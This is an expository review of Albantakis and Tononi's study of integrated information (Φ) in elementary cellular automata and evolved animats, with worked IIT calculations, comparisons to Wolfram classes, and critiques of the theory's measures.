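# Albantakis and Tononi on Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power in Cellular Automata and Animats

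## The question and how cause-effect power is measured

A cellular automaton is a collection of identical cells that all update at each time step by the same rule. Simple rules can produce intricate patterns, and researchers have mostly classified cellular automata by these patterns. Albantakis and Tononi (2015), in *The Intrinsic Cause-Effect Power of Discrete Dynamical Systems*, looked instead at how the cells affect one another. They asked whether a system whose parts constrain each other in many tightly bound ways also shows complex behavior, and whether either property can occur without the other.

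Albantakis and Tononi examined two kinds of small system, elementary cellular automata and animats. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of two-state cells in which each cell responds only to itself and its two neighbours. An animat is a small simulated agent whose network of logic gates evolves by mutation and selection on a task. An automaton runs in isolation, so its behaviour must come from its own rule, and Albantakis and Tononi predicted that a causally poor automaton could not produce interesting behaviour. They expected a looser link between causal structure and behaviour in animats, because input from the surroundings can drive complicated activity through a trivial network.

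Albantakis and Tononi take their measures from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that Tononi introduced in 2004. IIT starts from features it takes every experience to have, such as being specific and unified, and turns each into a requirement on physical systems. It identifies experience with a system's irreducible causal power over itself. The 2015 study uses the mathematics of version 3.0 of the theory, which Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi set out in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014). A reader who rejects IIT's claim about experience can still take the numbers as a description of how a network's parts constrain one another. "Intrinsic" in the title means that only these internal constraints count, not any pattern an outside observer might see.

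### From a rule to a table of transitions

Three two-state cells have eight possible arrangements. A rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each arrangement, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, each named by the number its eight outputs form in binary. Rule 232 (11101000) is also called the majority rule because it turns a cell on whenever at least two of the three cells it depends on were on. When the ends of the row are joined into a ring, every cell acts as a logic gate that receives input from itself and its two neighbours and sends output to the same three cells.

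All the IIT quantities are calculated from the system's transition probability matrix. To build this table, the investigator sets the system into every possible state (64 for six cells) and records the state that follows one step later. Every starting state gets equal weight, even one that the system would never reach when left to run. The matrix therefore includes the effects of connections that matter only in unvisited states, which measures based on observed frequencies miss.

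### One cell, then two

The worked example in the 2015 paper is a ring of six cells, A to F, under the majority rule. Its state is 111000, meaning that A, B and C are on and the others are off. Every cell already matches the majority of its neighbourhood, so an observer would never see the ring change.

Knowing only that cell A is on now, we can infer that at least two of its inputs (F, A and B) were on one step ago. Four of the eight possible past states of those inputs meet this condition, each with probability 1/4. Without knowing A's state, all eight would have probability 1/8. IIT 3.0 compares the two distributions by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves, and the distance between two states is the number of cells in which they differ. Here, a probability of 1/8 must move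 from each of the four qualifying states to one of the other four. Two of these moves cover a distance of one and two cover a distance of two, so A's cause information is 2 × 1/8 + 2 × 2/8 = 0.75.

A feeds into the next states of F, A and B. If A is on and all other inputs are random, each of these cells comes on with probability 3/4, because it is off only when both its other inputs are off. If A is random too, the probability is 1/2. The probability shifts by 1/4 for each of the three cells, so the effect information is again 0.75. The backward and forward distributions together form A's cause-effect repertoire, which gives the probabilities of the system's possible previous and next states given A's present state.

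A pair of cells must pass a further test, because IIT calls an element or a set of elements a mechanism only if it constrains the past and the future in a way that its parts do not. The test cuts the connections between parts, replacing them with random noise, and measures how much the repertoire changes. Among all possible cuts, the smallest change is φ (small phi). If φ is zero, the element or set is reducible.

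When A and B are both on, they constrain the likely past states of B, C and F. The weight of each past state of these three cells is the probability that A would have come on times the probability that B would have. The past state of A lies outside the chosen set, so a separate coin toss replaces it in each gate. If B, C and F were all on, A and B would both certainly come on, so the weight is 1. If B and C were on and F was off, B would certainly come on but A would do so only half the time, so the weight is 1/2. The five nonzero weights are 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and dividing them by their sum of 2.5 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The cut that changes these probabilities least makes C a coin toss, while A and B still constrain B and F.

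| Past state of B, C, F | Intact | With C cut free |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 110 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 101 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 011 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.05 |

The middle column becomes the right-hand one when a probability of 0.1 moves from 111 to 101, 0.05 from 110 to 100, and 0.05 from 011 to 001. Each move flips only C, a distance of one, so the total is 0.2.

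Cell A is an input to both gates as well, so leaving it out needs a reason. IIT repeats the calculation over every possible set of cells and keeps the set with the highest value. Over all four inputs, F, A, B and C, six past states are possible, each with probability 1/6. In four of the six, A and B were both on, and the state of C then made no difference. Freeing C therefore costs only 1/6, about 0.17, and the smaller set wins. (Anyone checking the paper's equations should know that one of them omits A from what remains after the cut, and another prints the 1/6 as 0.2.)

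On the effect side, the best set is A and B themselves. When both are on, both will certainly be on at the next step. If a cut removes A's contribution, the prediction depends on B's state alone, and each cell's probability of being on falls from 1 to 3/4. The loss is 1/4 for each cell, or 0.5 in total. IIT takes the smaller of the cause and effect values, because it holds that a mechanism needs both kinds of power, so φ for the pair is 0.2. The pair's concept consists of the cause repertoire over B, C and F, the effect repertoire over A and B, and the value 0.2. Its order is two, the number of elements in the mechanism.

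A and D fail the same test because they sit on opposite sides of the ring and share no inputs or outputs, so a cut between them changes nothing.

### From concepts to Φ

In state 111000, the ring has 14 concepts, six elementary (one for each cell) and eight higher-order. The higher-order concepts belong to the four neighbouring pairs whose cells are in the same state, the pairs AC and DF, and the triplets ABC and DEF. A neighbouring pair whose cells are in different states, such as C (on) and D (off), has no concept because the two cells have opposite effects on their shared outputs, and these effects cancel.

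The full set of concepts is the system's cause-effect structure. To find out whether the system is more than a collection of separate pieces, IIT applies one-way cuts, which silence every connection from one group of cells to the rest and leave the return connections alone. A group that influences the remainder without being open to influence from it, or the reverse, does not count as integrated with it. Φ (big phi) is the change in the whole structure under the one-way cut that changes it least:

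Φ = minimum over one-way cuts of D(intact structure, cut structure)

D is an extended earth mover's distance. The quantity moved is now the φ of each concept, and the distance is how far the concept's repertoires have to shift. In the example, the cut that makes the least difference disables the connections from A, B and C to D, E and F. There are two of these, C to D and A to F. The cut leaves only the concepts of B, E, AB and BC unchanged. The resulting Φ is 0.83, even though the ring's state never changes.

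Any subset of the six cells might have its own Φ, so IIT also calculates Φ for each subset, holding the cells outside it fixed as background. A complex is a set whose Φ is above zero and higher than that of any set overlapping it. Albantakis and Tononi use Occam's razor to justify ruling out overlapping complexes, which would count the same causal power more than once. In this example, the whole ring has the highest Φ, so it is a complex. If the cells followed different rules, A, B and C might form the main complex and D, E and F a lesser one, and the six cells together would then not count as an entity.

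### Why the systems are so small

These searches are nested. A system of n elements has 2ⁿ − 1 candidate mechanisms. Each must be tested against every set of possible causes and effects under every cut, and the whole procedure is repeated for each cut of the system and for each subset. Hanson and Walker (2023), in *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory*, estimate that a system of m elements requires about 13ᵐ elementary distance calculations. That is nearly five million for six cells and about 5 × 10⁵⁵ for fifty, the width at which the 2015 paper displays its example patterns. An earlier published estimate was 53ᵐ, but run times of 1, 16 and 9,900 seconds for three, five and seven elements fit 13ᵐ much better.

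Albantakis and Tononi also limited the number of states they evaluated. For a ring of N cells, they averaged Φ over N + 1 states instead of all 2ᴺ, choosing states with different numbers of cells on. They argued that the sample is representative because all cells share one rule and symmetric states have redundant structures. Work on the theory still typically relies on very small examples. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, describes the usual IIT example as three to six binary units. She grants that rigorous calculation is intractable beyond very small networks, but maintains that lessons about types of architecture carry over to larger ones. Critics are less satisfied with small examples, and Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrated information theory* that nobody has computed the measures on a realistic model of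 any physical system.

### Version 4.0 and the choice of measure

The values above all belong to IIT 3.0. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, dropped the earth mover's distance for a measure called the intrinsic difference. On the effect side it takes the form

p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the probability of one particular next state given the mechanism's present state, and q is the probability of that next state averaged over all the states the mechanism could be in. The old distance compares two whole distributions. The new measure looks for the single state with the highest value, and the factor p in front penalises a mechanism whose influence is spread over many outcomes.

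For cell A, the earth mover's distance gives an effect of 0.25 on A itself, 0.5 on A and B, and 0.75 on A, B and F, so each added output raises the value by 0.25. The new formula gives 0.44, 0.48 and 0.40 for the same sets. The value falls when F is added because no single outcome for three cells is very likely.

The meaning of Φ also changed in version 4.0. A separate quantity, φₛ or system integrated information, now measures the loss under the least harmful cut and determines which sets of elements are complexes. Φ is now the sum of the φ values of all the concepts, renamed distinctions, and of the relations among them, meaning the overlaps between their causes and effects. The values are therefore on a different scale. The preprint of that work, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), reports a φₛ of 1.74 and a Φ of 7.65 for a ring of six slightly noisy units that copy one another,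 but neither value can usefully be compared with the 0.83 of the majority ring. The revision didn't make the computation easier. The preprint describes "multiple, nested combinatorial explosions" and limits full analysis to idealised systems of a few units.

The theory's ability to swap one distance for another is relevant to an older objection. In *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) argued that if Φ is a fundamental quantity like mass or charge, the axioms should allow only one formula. But the axioms allow several. Counting the cells that differ is a natural distance between states when cells are simply on or off, but other kinds of state allow many distances, and the earth mover's distance is only one way to compare distributions. Simulations of variant measures show that such choices can greatly change the results even in small systems.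 Barrett and Mediano also objected that Φ requires a finite set of states and memoryless dynamics, in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next. These requirements are serious problems for applying Φ to brains, but not to the automata or the animats, which are finite and memoryless by construction.

Albantakis and colleagues agree that the measure should be unique, and they claim that only the intrinsic difference has three properties that match the theory's postulates. They say it is zero exactly when the system makes no difference, it rises when the system grows without noise and falls when the growth adds only noise, and it concerns one specific state. This answers the complaint that the choice was arbitrary, but it leaves open whether reflection on experience dictates those three properties. They also concede that the formula on the cause side is not strictly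 an intrinsic difference between two distributions. Their reply does not justify the 2015 values, which were calculated with the distance measure that the revision discarded. Barrett and colleagues still consider it unproven that only one algorithm fits the axioms.

Hanson and Walker found a different fault, which remains even when the formulas of version 3.0 are followed exactly. Several sets of elements can tie as a mechanism's most irreducible cause. The tied sets have the same φ but different repertoires, and since Φ depends on the repertoires, its value depends on which set the investigator picks. For one AND gate and one OR gate wired to each other, Hanson and Walker followed every branch and obtained 83 admissible values of Φ, including zero. Only one of ten systems from the literature had a unique value. For three others, the admissible values included both zero and positive numbers,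 so the theory does not determine whether those systems are integrated.

Oizumi and colleagues preferred the largest of the tied sets. Krohn and Ostwald (2016) drew attention to the same ties in *Computing Integrated Information*, and Hanson and Walker credit them with proposing the smallest set. Neither rule helps when the tied sets are of equal size. Hanson and Walker demonstrate this with three majority gates that each read all three cells, which is rule 232 on a ring of three. The six-cell example also contains a tie between sets of equal size. By mirror symmetry, the cause repertoire of A and B over A, C and F is exactly as irreducible as the one over B, C and F, and nothing in the definitions favours the set that the paper reports.

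Version 4.0 adds rules for breaking ties, such as preferring, among tied cause or effect states of a system, the one with the higher integrated information. It is hard to estimate how much ties distort the 2015 results, because Hanson and Walker's ten systems include none of the automata in that study. Breaking ties arbitrarily but consistently distorts a comparison between rules less than a judgment about whether one particular system is integrated. But Hanson and Walker suspect that symmetry makes ties more likely, so the automata may be prone to them, since a ring of identical cells is highly symmetric.

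## What the measures show in elementary cellular automata

The 256 elementary rules fall into 88 classes of at most four rules, each class named after its lowest-numbered member. Rules in the same class differ only by swapping 0 and 1, swapping left and right, or both, so they behave equivalently and have identical Φ. Albantakis and Tononi analysed all 88 classes on rings of five and six cells, and a selection on rings of three to seven. For each rule, they averaged Φ, the number of concepts and the sum of the concepts' φ over the N + 1 states they sampled.

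They compared these averages with Stephen Wolfram's four classes of automata, which group rules by what they do from random starting states. Class I rules soon make every cell the same. Class II rules settle into a fixed pattern or a short repeating cycle. Class III rules produce patterns that look random. Class IV rules mix order and randomness, often with small structures that travel along the row and collide. Rule 110, a Class IV rule, can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable pattern.

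### Φ across the four classes

With five cells, class I rules have few concepts and a Φ at or near zero. Class II rules range from having as few concepts as class I rules to having as many as class IV rules. Class III rules have the highest Φ but only a moderate number of concepts, so their concepts must on average be stronger. Class IV rules have many concepts and an intermediate to high Φ. Φ is therefore higher for rules that look random than for rules that most people would call complex. The results are similar with six cells, except that four class III rules (18, 90, 105 and 150) have fewer concepts when the number of cells is even.

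Class IV rules stand out because, on rings of up to seven cells, every one of them has states with concepts of all possible orders, from single cells up to the whole ring. Albantakis and Tononi speculate that a rule may need this property to be capable of universal computation. They base this on a handful of rules, and researchers disagree about which rules belong to the class. Cassiano and Barbosa (2014), in *Information Integration in Elementary Cellular Automata*, count only two class IV rules among the 88. They put rule 225 in class III, although it is equivalent to rule 106, which has the highest Φ of any class IV rule in the 2015 study.

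### Why the rules differ

Rule 0 turns every cell off regardless of the previous state, so the present state carries no information about the past. There are therefore no concepts, and Φ is zero. Rule 204 leaves every cell as it is, and rule 51 flips every cell at every step. Under both rules, each cell depends only on itself, so cutting the ring anywhere loses nothing, and Φ is again zero.

Rule 128 is an AND gate, which turns a cell on only if all three cells in its neighbourhood were on. The cells interact and the ring forms a complex, but only single cells have concepts. If cell A is off, then A and both its neighbours will be off at the next step. Knowing that one of the neighbours is also off adds nothing to that prediction, so groups of cells have no power beyond that of their members. Rule 170, under which each cell copies its right-hand neighbour, also has only single-cell concepts,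 but they are more selective than those of rule 128, and Φ reaches 1, the highest value for any rule of this kind.

Under rule 90, each cell becomes the exclusive-or (XOR) of its two neighbours, so it turns on only if exactly one of them was on. If cell B sits between A and C, and C is random, then knowing that A is off doesn't help predict B's next state, because B is as likely to be on as off. But the states of A and C together determine B's next state. Single cells therefore have no concepts, while groups have highly irreducible ones. On a ring with an even number of cells, the only concepts belong to pairs of cells with one cell between them.

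Under rule 106, a cell copies its right-hand neighbour unless the cell and its left-hand neighbour were both on, in which case it takes the opposite value. When all five cells are off, each of the 31 possible sets of cells has a concept.

Rule 74 is in class II, but it too has all 31 concepts in that state, and its average Φ is well above that of the majority rule. Written in binary, it is one digit away from a class III rule and one digit away from a class IV rule:

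- Rule 74: 01001010
- Rule 90: 01011010
- Rule 106: 01101010

Albantakis and Tononi infer that class II rules with a rich causal structure may have the potential to evolve complex behaviour, because a small change would be enough to produce it. They also note that other researchers have classified rule 154, the class II rule with the highest Φ, as locally chaotic.

The one-digit distance is weak evidence by itself. Rule 128, a class I rule with only single-cell concepts, is also one digit away from random-looking behaviour, since changing its last digit gives rule 129, which is equivalent to the class III rule 126. Showing that Φ measures evolutionary potential would require comparing how often single-digit changes lead to class III or IV from high-Φ rules and from low-Φ rules. Albantakis and Tononi do not report this comparison.

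### Φ, pattern length and simpler indicators

A finite ring must eventually repeat an earlier state. The number of steps it takes to do so is its transient length, and a long transient suggests rich dynamics. Albantakis and Tononi ranked the rules by their longest transient over all starting states and compared this ranking with the ranking by Φ. They paired Φ on six cells with transients on fourteen, and Φ on five cells with transients on fifteen, because some rules behave differently on rings with odd and even numbers of cells. The rank correlations were 0.59 and 0.53. The number of concepts correlated less strongly with transient length, at 0.49 and 0.40, which suggests that irreducibility matters as well as the number of mechanisms. Even at 0.59, the ranking by Φ accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ranking by transient length.

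Φ on five cells was correlated with the variety of the patterns. The correlation was 0.60 with the number of different three-by-three blocks in a rule's pattern, 0.61 with a compression-based estimate of how hard the pattern is to describe briefly, and 0.65 with an entropy-based estimate.

Researchers had already proposed several indicators of complexity that can be calculated from the rule alone. Langton's λ is the fraction of a rule's eight outputs that are 1 or the fraction that are 0, whichever is smaller. The sensitivity μ is the fraction of cases in which flipping one of the three inputs changes the output. Wuensche's Z is the probability that knowing part of a past neighbourhood determines the next cell in it. Low values of all three indicate that many pasts lead to the same present. A cell's state then gives little information about what came before, so φ is low too.

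| Rule | Class | λ | μ | Concepts on five cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | I | 0 | 0 | None |
| 128 | I | 1/8 | 1/4 | Single cells only |
| 51 and 204 | II | 1/2 | 1/3 | None |
| 170 | II | 1/2 | 1/3 | Single cells only |
| 232 | II | 1/2 | 1/2 | Many, but weak |
| 74 | II | 3/8 | 7/12 | All orders |
| 90 | III | 1/2 | 2/3 | Groups only |
| 106 | IV | 1/2 | 2/3 | All orders |

The rules with the highest Φ all have a λ of 1/2, but so do rules 51 and 204, whose Φ is zero. Of the three indicators, μ correlates most strongly with Φ because, like Φ, it depends on whether changing an input makes a difference. But μ is calculated by changing one input at a time, so it doesn't capture what groups of cells do together. As a result, μ is higher for rule 204, in which the cells never interact, than for rule 128, in which they do.

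Albantakis and Tononi suggest that their measures could narrow the search for complex rules. They do not report how well μ predicts transient length, so it is unclear whether Φ would be a better guide than μ, which takes only a minute to work out by hand.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Albantakis and Tononi conclude that high values of the measures appear to be necessary for class III and IV behaviour but do not guarantee it. The second half of this claim is secure, because rule 74 has a rich causal structure but settles into simple behaviour. Even rule 106, when started from a single cell that is on, only shifts that cell to the left forever.

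Necessity is harder to establish. For rules 51 and 204 the argument is purely logical, because no pattern can spread between cells that do not affect one another. In other cases, the claim rests on observations of small rings, and Albantakis and Tononi do not say how high a value must be. A minimum number of concepts would not work on rings with an even number of cells, because rule 90 has six concepts on six cells, no more than the AND rule can have.

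Sampling states adds some uncertainty. Rotating a ring leaves its causal structure unchanged, so there are eight distinct arrangements of five cells and fourteen of six. Taking one state for each possible number of lit cells covers six of the eight and seven of the fourteen. It also overweights the two uniform states, which make up a third of the five-cell sample but only 2 of the 32 possible states. A different sample could easily change the order of rules with similar averages.

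It is unlikely to explain the gap between the extremes, which widens as the ring grows. Under rules 32 and 128, Φ stays low as the ring grows from three cells to seven, because any cut destroys only one concept. Under rules 30, 106 and 110, Φ rises almost exponentially, along with the number of groups of cells that have concepts.

### Being and happening

Albantakis and Tononi describe causal structure as what a system "is" and its observed pattern as what is "happening" in it. Two systems can share either one and differ in the other. If a single cell is on, rules 0, 128 and 232 all turn the whole ring off at the next step. The resulting patterns are identical, but rule 0 has no concepts, rule 128 has only single-cell concepts, and rule 232 has many higher-order concepts. From the same start, rules 2, 74 and 106 all produce the same sliding dot, although they differ causally and rule 106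 belongs to a different Wolfram class from the other two.

Conversely, rules 204 and 51 have equivalent causal structures, although a ring never changes under rule 204 and every cell flips at each step under rule 51. The same is true of the majority rule, which settles into a fixed pattern, and its negation, rule 23, which alternates between two patterns. Reversing every output changes which state comes next but not how strongly the cells constrain one another.

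The first kind of mismatch disappears if the observer may start the ring in every possible state. Φ is calculated from the ring's transition table, which also determines every pattern the ring can produce, and Wolfram's classes already rely on many starting states, as Albantakis and Tononi acknowledge. The second kind remains even for an observer who has seen everything the ring can do. Albantakis and Tononi therefore doubt that the distinction between fixed and periodic behaviour is useful, since the distinction makes no difference "for the system itself". One could equally conclude that Φ leaves something out, because a blinking cell can keep time, unlike a frozen one.

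### Other measures of integration

Cassiano and Barbosa had measured integration in the same 88 classes a year earlier, on rings of eleven and twelve cells. They used total correlation, which is the sum of the uncertainties of the individual cells minus the uncertainty of the whole ring. It is zero when the cells are statistically independent. They calculated it for the states a ring ends up in after a random start, and again for rings in which each cell deviates from the rule with a small probability.

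Rules 51 and 204 have zero total correlation and zero Φ, but the two measures differ sharply for other rules. The majority rule on eleven cells reaches a total correlation of 9.67 bits, out of a possible 10, when the error rate is one in a thousand. The errors eventually drive the ring to a state in which nearly all cells agree, so the rest can be inferred from any one cell. Rule 225, which is equivalent to rule 106, has less than half a bit on either ring when the error rate is one in a hundred. Cassiano and Barbosa found the highest values in classes II and III and only modest ones in class IV. They concluded that universal computation requires much more than the ability to integrate information.

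The measures disagree because total correlation depends on the states a ring visits. Rule 150, under which a cell turns on if an odd number of its three inputs were on, is reversible on eleven cells, so no two states lead to the same next state. A ring that starts in a random state therefore stays random, and its cells look independent even if they strongly affect one another. Φ avoids this problem because its transition table gives every starting state equal weight.

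Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity*, set aside IIT's claims about consciousness and adapted an earlier version of its measure, from 2008. The adapted measure is how much better a whole system predicts its own future than its two halves do separately, corrected for information the halves share. They estimated it from observed behaviour, so they could use rows of 10,000 cells, far too many for IIT 3.0.

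Mediano and colleagues found that average integration rises with each Wolfram class. Classes III and IV score much higher than classes I and II, and class IV scores slightly higher than class III, which had been highest in the 2015 study. The small difference between the top two classes deserves little weight, because Mediano and colleagues left out borderline rules and nobody has a general procedure for telling the two classes apart. In rules 54 and 110, they found integration concentrated in stationary structures, moving structures and the collisions between them. Like Albantakis and Tononi, they suggest that integration is necessary but not sufficient for universal computation. Because two quite different measures separate simple rules from the rest, the broad pattern of 2015 is less likely to be an artefact of tiny rings or of one formula.

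### Aaronson's grid of XOR gates

These results don't show that Φ measures consciousness, and rule 90 is close to the standard counterexample. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that some very simple systems have an enormous Φ. His main example multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, an operation used in error correction for CDs and DVDs. Each output depends on all the inputs, so any division of the system cuts off a great deal of information. With around 10¹⁴ variables, the system's Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for the human brain. Aaronson also expected an enormous Φ from networks of XOR gates with only a few connections each, provided that every large group of gates is linked to many others. He accepted that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness, but thought it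 absurd to call it sufficient.

Tononi accepted the conclusion. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi replied that even a plain two-dimensional grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. Tononi argued that science often overturns common sense and that a theory of consciousness should be tested against facts about the brain. IIT can explain, for instance, why losing the cerebellum hardly affects our consciousness, although it contains most of the brain's neurons. He added that seeing a blank wall is a richly structured experience, in which every point lies to the left or right of others and near to or far from them. He argued that something physical must supply these relations and that a grid has the right form to do it.

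Aaronson answered that we can check a theory of consciousness only against clear cases. If a new thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we would discard the thermometer. He also accused Tononi of relying on intuition selectively. If we may not assume that a grid lacks consciousness, the same rule applies to whether the cerebellum has a consciousness of its own, and the low Φ that IIT assigns to the cerebellum doesn't count in the theory's favor.

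Aaronson also observed that gates in a single line would have only a tiny Φ, and he asked why looking at a rope should count for less than looking at a wall. This is true of the older measure he used, which measures the information that crosses a cut, because dividing a line or a ring in two severs only a few connections, however long it is. Version 3.0 adds up the changes to all concepts, and the number of concepts can grow with the ring. The steep rise under rules 30, 106 and 110 suggests that one-dimensional systems may also reach a high Φ in this version, though seven cells are too few to confirm this.

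Albantakis returned to the issue in 2025, arguing that any theory with precise conditions for consciousness implies some minimal system that meets them. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and critics have pointed out that a handful of neurons could meet that description. A theorist can exclude such cases by requiring a minimum size or biological material. Albantakis calls this unscientific if the extra condition explains nothing and serves only "to avoid an uncomfortable implication". In her view, we can test theories only on healthy adult humans, who can report their experience, and must then accept what the successful theory implies about everything else.

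This is a good defence of tiny conscious systems, but Aaronson had already said he could tolerate a slightly conscious thermostat. He objected that IIT rates a large, trivial grid as more conscious than a human being. Albantakis's argument covers that case only if tests on humans can establish the theory firmly enough to outweigh our confidence that the grid feels nothing. Aaronson regards that confidence as part of the evidence any theory has to fit.

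## What the measures show in evolved animats

Unlike an isolated automaton, an animat has sensors, through which its surroundings can keep it active. If two elements each copy a different sensor, their states vary as much as the sensors' states do, but neither element affects the other and Φ is zero. Albantakis and Tononi still expected evolution to link activity to causal structure when an animat needs to remember what it has sensed to succeed.

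Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues evolved the animats and measured their fitness, concepts and Φ in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014). The 2015 paper added state entropy and transient length, two measures of the same animats' activity.

### The block-catching tasks

Each animat moves along the bottom of a world 16 units wide and 36 units high, whose left and right edges join. One block falls at a time, moving one unit down and one unit sideways at each step. The animat is three units wide, with a sensor at each end and a blind spot in the middle. A sensor is on when part of the block is directly above it. Two motors move the animat left or right. Up to four hidden elements, all deterministic logic gates, can connect the sensors to the motors. The animat catches the block if the two overlap after 36 steps, and avoids it otherwise.

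The four tasks differ in which sizes of block the animat should catch.

| Task | Catch | Avoid | Average final fitness | Perfect at the end (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94.2% | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94.0% | 22 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 82.9% | 0 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 79.5% | 0 |

In Task 1, only the larger block can switch on both sensors at once, so a single reading can reveal its size. The animat still needs some memory, because it takes two readings to tell which way a block is moving. In Task 2, neither block can cover both sensors, so the animat must work out size as well as direction from a sequence of readings. Task 3 has four sizes of block but makes similar demands on memory. In Task 4, every block can cover both sensors, and the animat must combine readings from at least three time steps.

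An animat's fitness is the share of 128 test trials it gets right. The trials include every starting position, both directions of movement and every block size in the task. For each task, Albantakis and colleagues ran 50 separate evolutions of 60,000 generations, with 100 animats in each generation. A genome determines each animat's wiring and logic, and the first generation has no connections. Genomes mutate at random when copied, and each additional correct trial raises an animat's chance of being copied by 2%.

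At the end of each run, Albantakis and colleagues traced the ancestors of one surviving animat back to the start. They analysed this line of descent at every 512th generation, averaging Φ over the states each animat entered during its trials.

The network sends nothing back to the sensors and receives nothing from the motors, so a complex can contain only hidden elements. If the hidden elements do not feed back to one another, Φ is zero and the animat counts as modular. A modular animat can still have memory, because an element may feed back to itself. This self-loop does not add to Φ because a single element cannot be cut in two.

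### Fitness, activity and Φ

State entropy measures how varied an animat's activity is during its trials:

H = −Σ pₛ log₂ pₛ

Here pₛ is the share of time that the four hidden elements and two motors spend in the joint state s. The maximum entropy is 6 bits, which would require all 64 states to be equally common. An element without inputs never changes state, so entropy tends to grow as evolution connects more elements.

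In Task 4, fitness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with state entropy, 0.79 with the number of concepts and 0.54 with Φ. These figures include every animat analysed from all 50 lines, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is because an animat may closely resemble its ancestor of 512 generations earlier. All the measures also start low in an unconnected network and tend to rise, which is enough to produce a correlation. Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues had already warned in *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats* (2011) that points along one line of descent are not independent and cannot be used to test significance.

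Among the final animats of the 50 lines, which are independent of one another, the correlation with fitness was 0.63 for state entropy and 0.56 for the number of concepts, both still highly significant. The correlation between Φ and fitness was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Albantakis and Tononi used a strict correction, multiplying every p-value by 40. Even a correlation of 0.44 between entropy and Φ narrowly missed significance after this correction (p = 0.053), so the result for Φ and fitness doesn't rule out a moderate relationship. Albantakis and Tononi explain the weaker link by noting that a high Φ carries no penalty for an animat, so even unsuccessful animats can have one.

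Albantakis and Tononi held the sensors fixed and counted the steps before each final animat began to repeat earlier states (its transient length). No animat took more than seven steps. The correlation between average transient length and Φ was 0.45 in Task 1 (p = 0.04), 0.46 in Task 2 (p = 0.03), 0.43 in Task 3 (p = 0.067) and 0.39 in Task 4 (p = 0.19), with all p-values corrected. Albantakis and Tononi see the trend especially in the simpler tasks, but with 50 animats per task the four correlations are too similar to rank. Some relationship is unsurprising because Φ requires feedback between elements, which can also lengthen transients.

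Transient length did not correlate with fitness. An animat needs varied behaviour while blocks are falling, but what its network would do under a frozen input does not affect its score. As Albantakis and Tononi had predicted, modular animats can also have high state entropy during their trials, so varied activity is poor evidence that an agent's network is integrated.

### Why feedback helps a small network

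Without feedback, a chain of elements can delay a signal by only one step per element, so the number of elements limits how long the network can retain information. Elements that feed back to one another can retain it longer. Albantakis and colleagues add that an integrated network can use higher-order concepts, which belong to groups of elements and require no extra elements or wiring. Four hidden elements can have up to 15 concepts in total.

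The best animat in Task 4 got 125 of its 128 trials right with only three hidden elements, A, B and C, and an average Φ of 1.13. While it follows a block to the right, it has five concepts, one for each element and one each for the pairs AC and BC. When A and C are both on, the network will next be in the state that drives the right-hand motor. An observer could interpret this pair as "keep going right". While the animat follows a block to the left, A and B have the corresponding role.

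Φ and the number of concepts were both higher on average in Task 4 than in Task 1, even though the Task 4 animats were less fit. The difference was clearer when Albantakis and colleagues compared only the seven fittest Task 4 lines, whose fitness matched the Task 1 average. Within individual lines, the average correlation between fitness and Φ was 0.11 in Task 1 and 0.50 in Task 4. All eight Task 4 lines that exceeded 90% fitness were integrated, and the best modular animat reached 89.8%. Albantakis and colleagues do not rule out a modular solution to Task 4 with four hidden elements, but none evolved.

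Modular networks did well in the easier tasks. The best one in Task 3 reached 96.1%. Of the final animats with perfect scores, 7 of 13 were modular in Task 1 and 6 of 22 in Task 2. The share of integrated solutions was higher in Task 2 than in Task 1, as the memory explanation predicts, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

For a better test of this explanation, Albantakis and colleagues kept the blocks from Task 1 but disabled one sensor, so the animat could not tell a block's size from a single reading. The number of concepts and Φ rose to about the levels seen in Task 4. Φ also rose when they disabled one motor, which forced the animat to coordinate its movements over several steps. Random errors in 1% of sensor readings had no such effect on average, although the 20 lines that performed best despite the errors evolved more concepts. Even with one sensor, integration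 was not essential for a high score, since one of the four lines that reached 98.4% was modular.

### How much variety do integrated networks have?

Six evolutions of Task 1 ended in a perfect integrated animat and seven in a perfect modular one, so integration offered no obvious advantage in solving the task. But Albantakis and Tononi found more variety among the integrated solutions. Across all generations and lines, the perfect integrated animats had 332 different behavioural strategies and the perfect modular ones had 44. For Task 2, the figures were 407 and 85. They argue that integrated networks can undergo more mutations without losing fitness. A population of them would then be more diverse, and some of its members might already be suited to new conditions.

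Many of the animats behind the 332 strategies are ancestors or descendants of one another and differ by mutations that left their fitness unchanged, so the strategies did not all evolve independently. A lineage that reaches perfect fitness early also has more time to accumulate variants, whatever its wiring. The count shows that integrated networks can vary widely and keep perfect fitness, but it can't be used to estimate how much more often evolution would reach a new strategy from an integrated network than from a modular one.

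The 13 perfect animats at the end of the Task 1 runs allow a fairer comparison, because each evolved separately. The six integrated animats all behaved differently from one another, although five of them had the same wiring diagram. The seven modular animats shared one wiring diagram and showed only two types of behaviour. This supports the claim about variety, but with very few cases.

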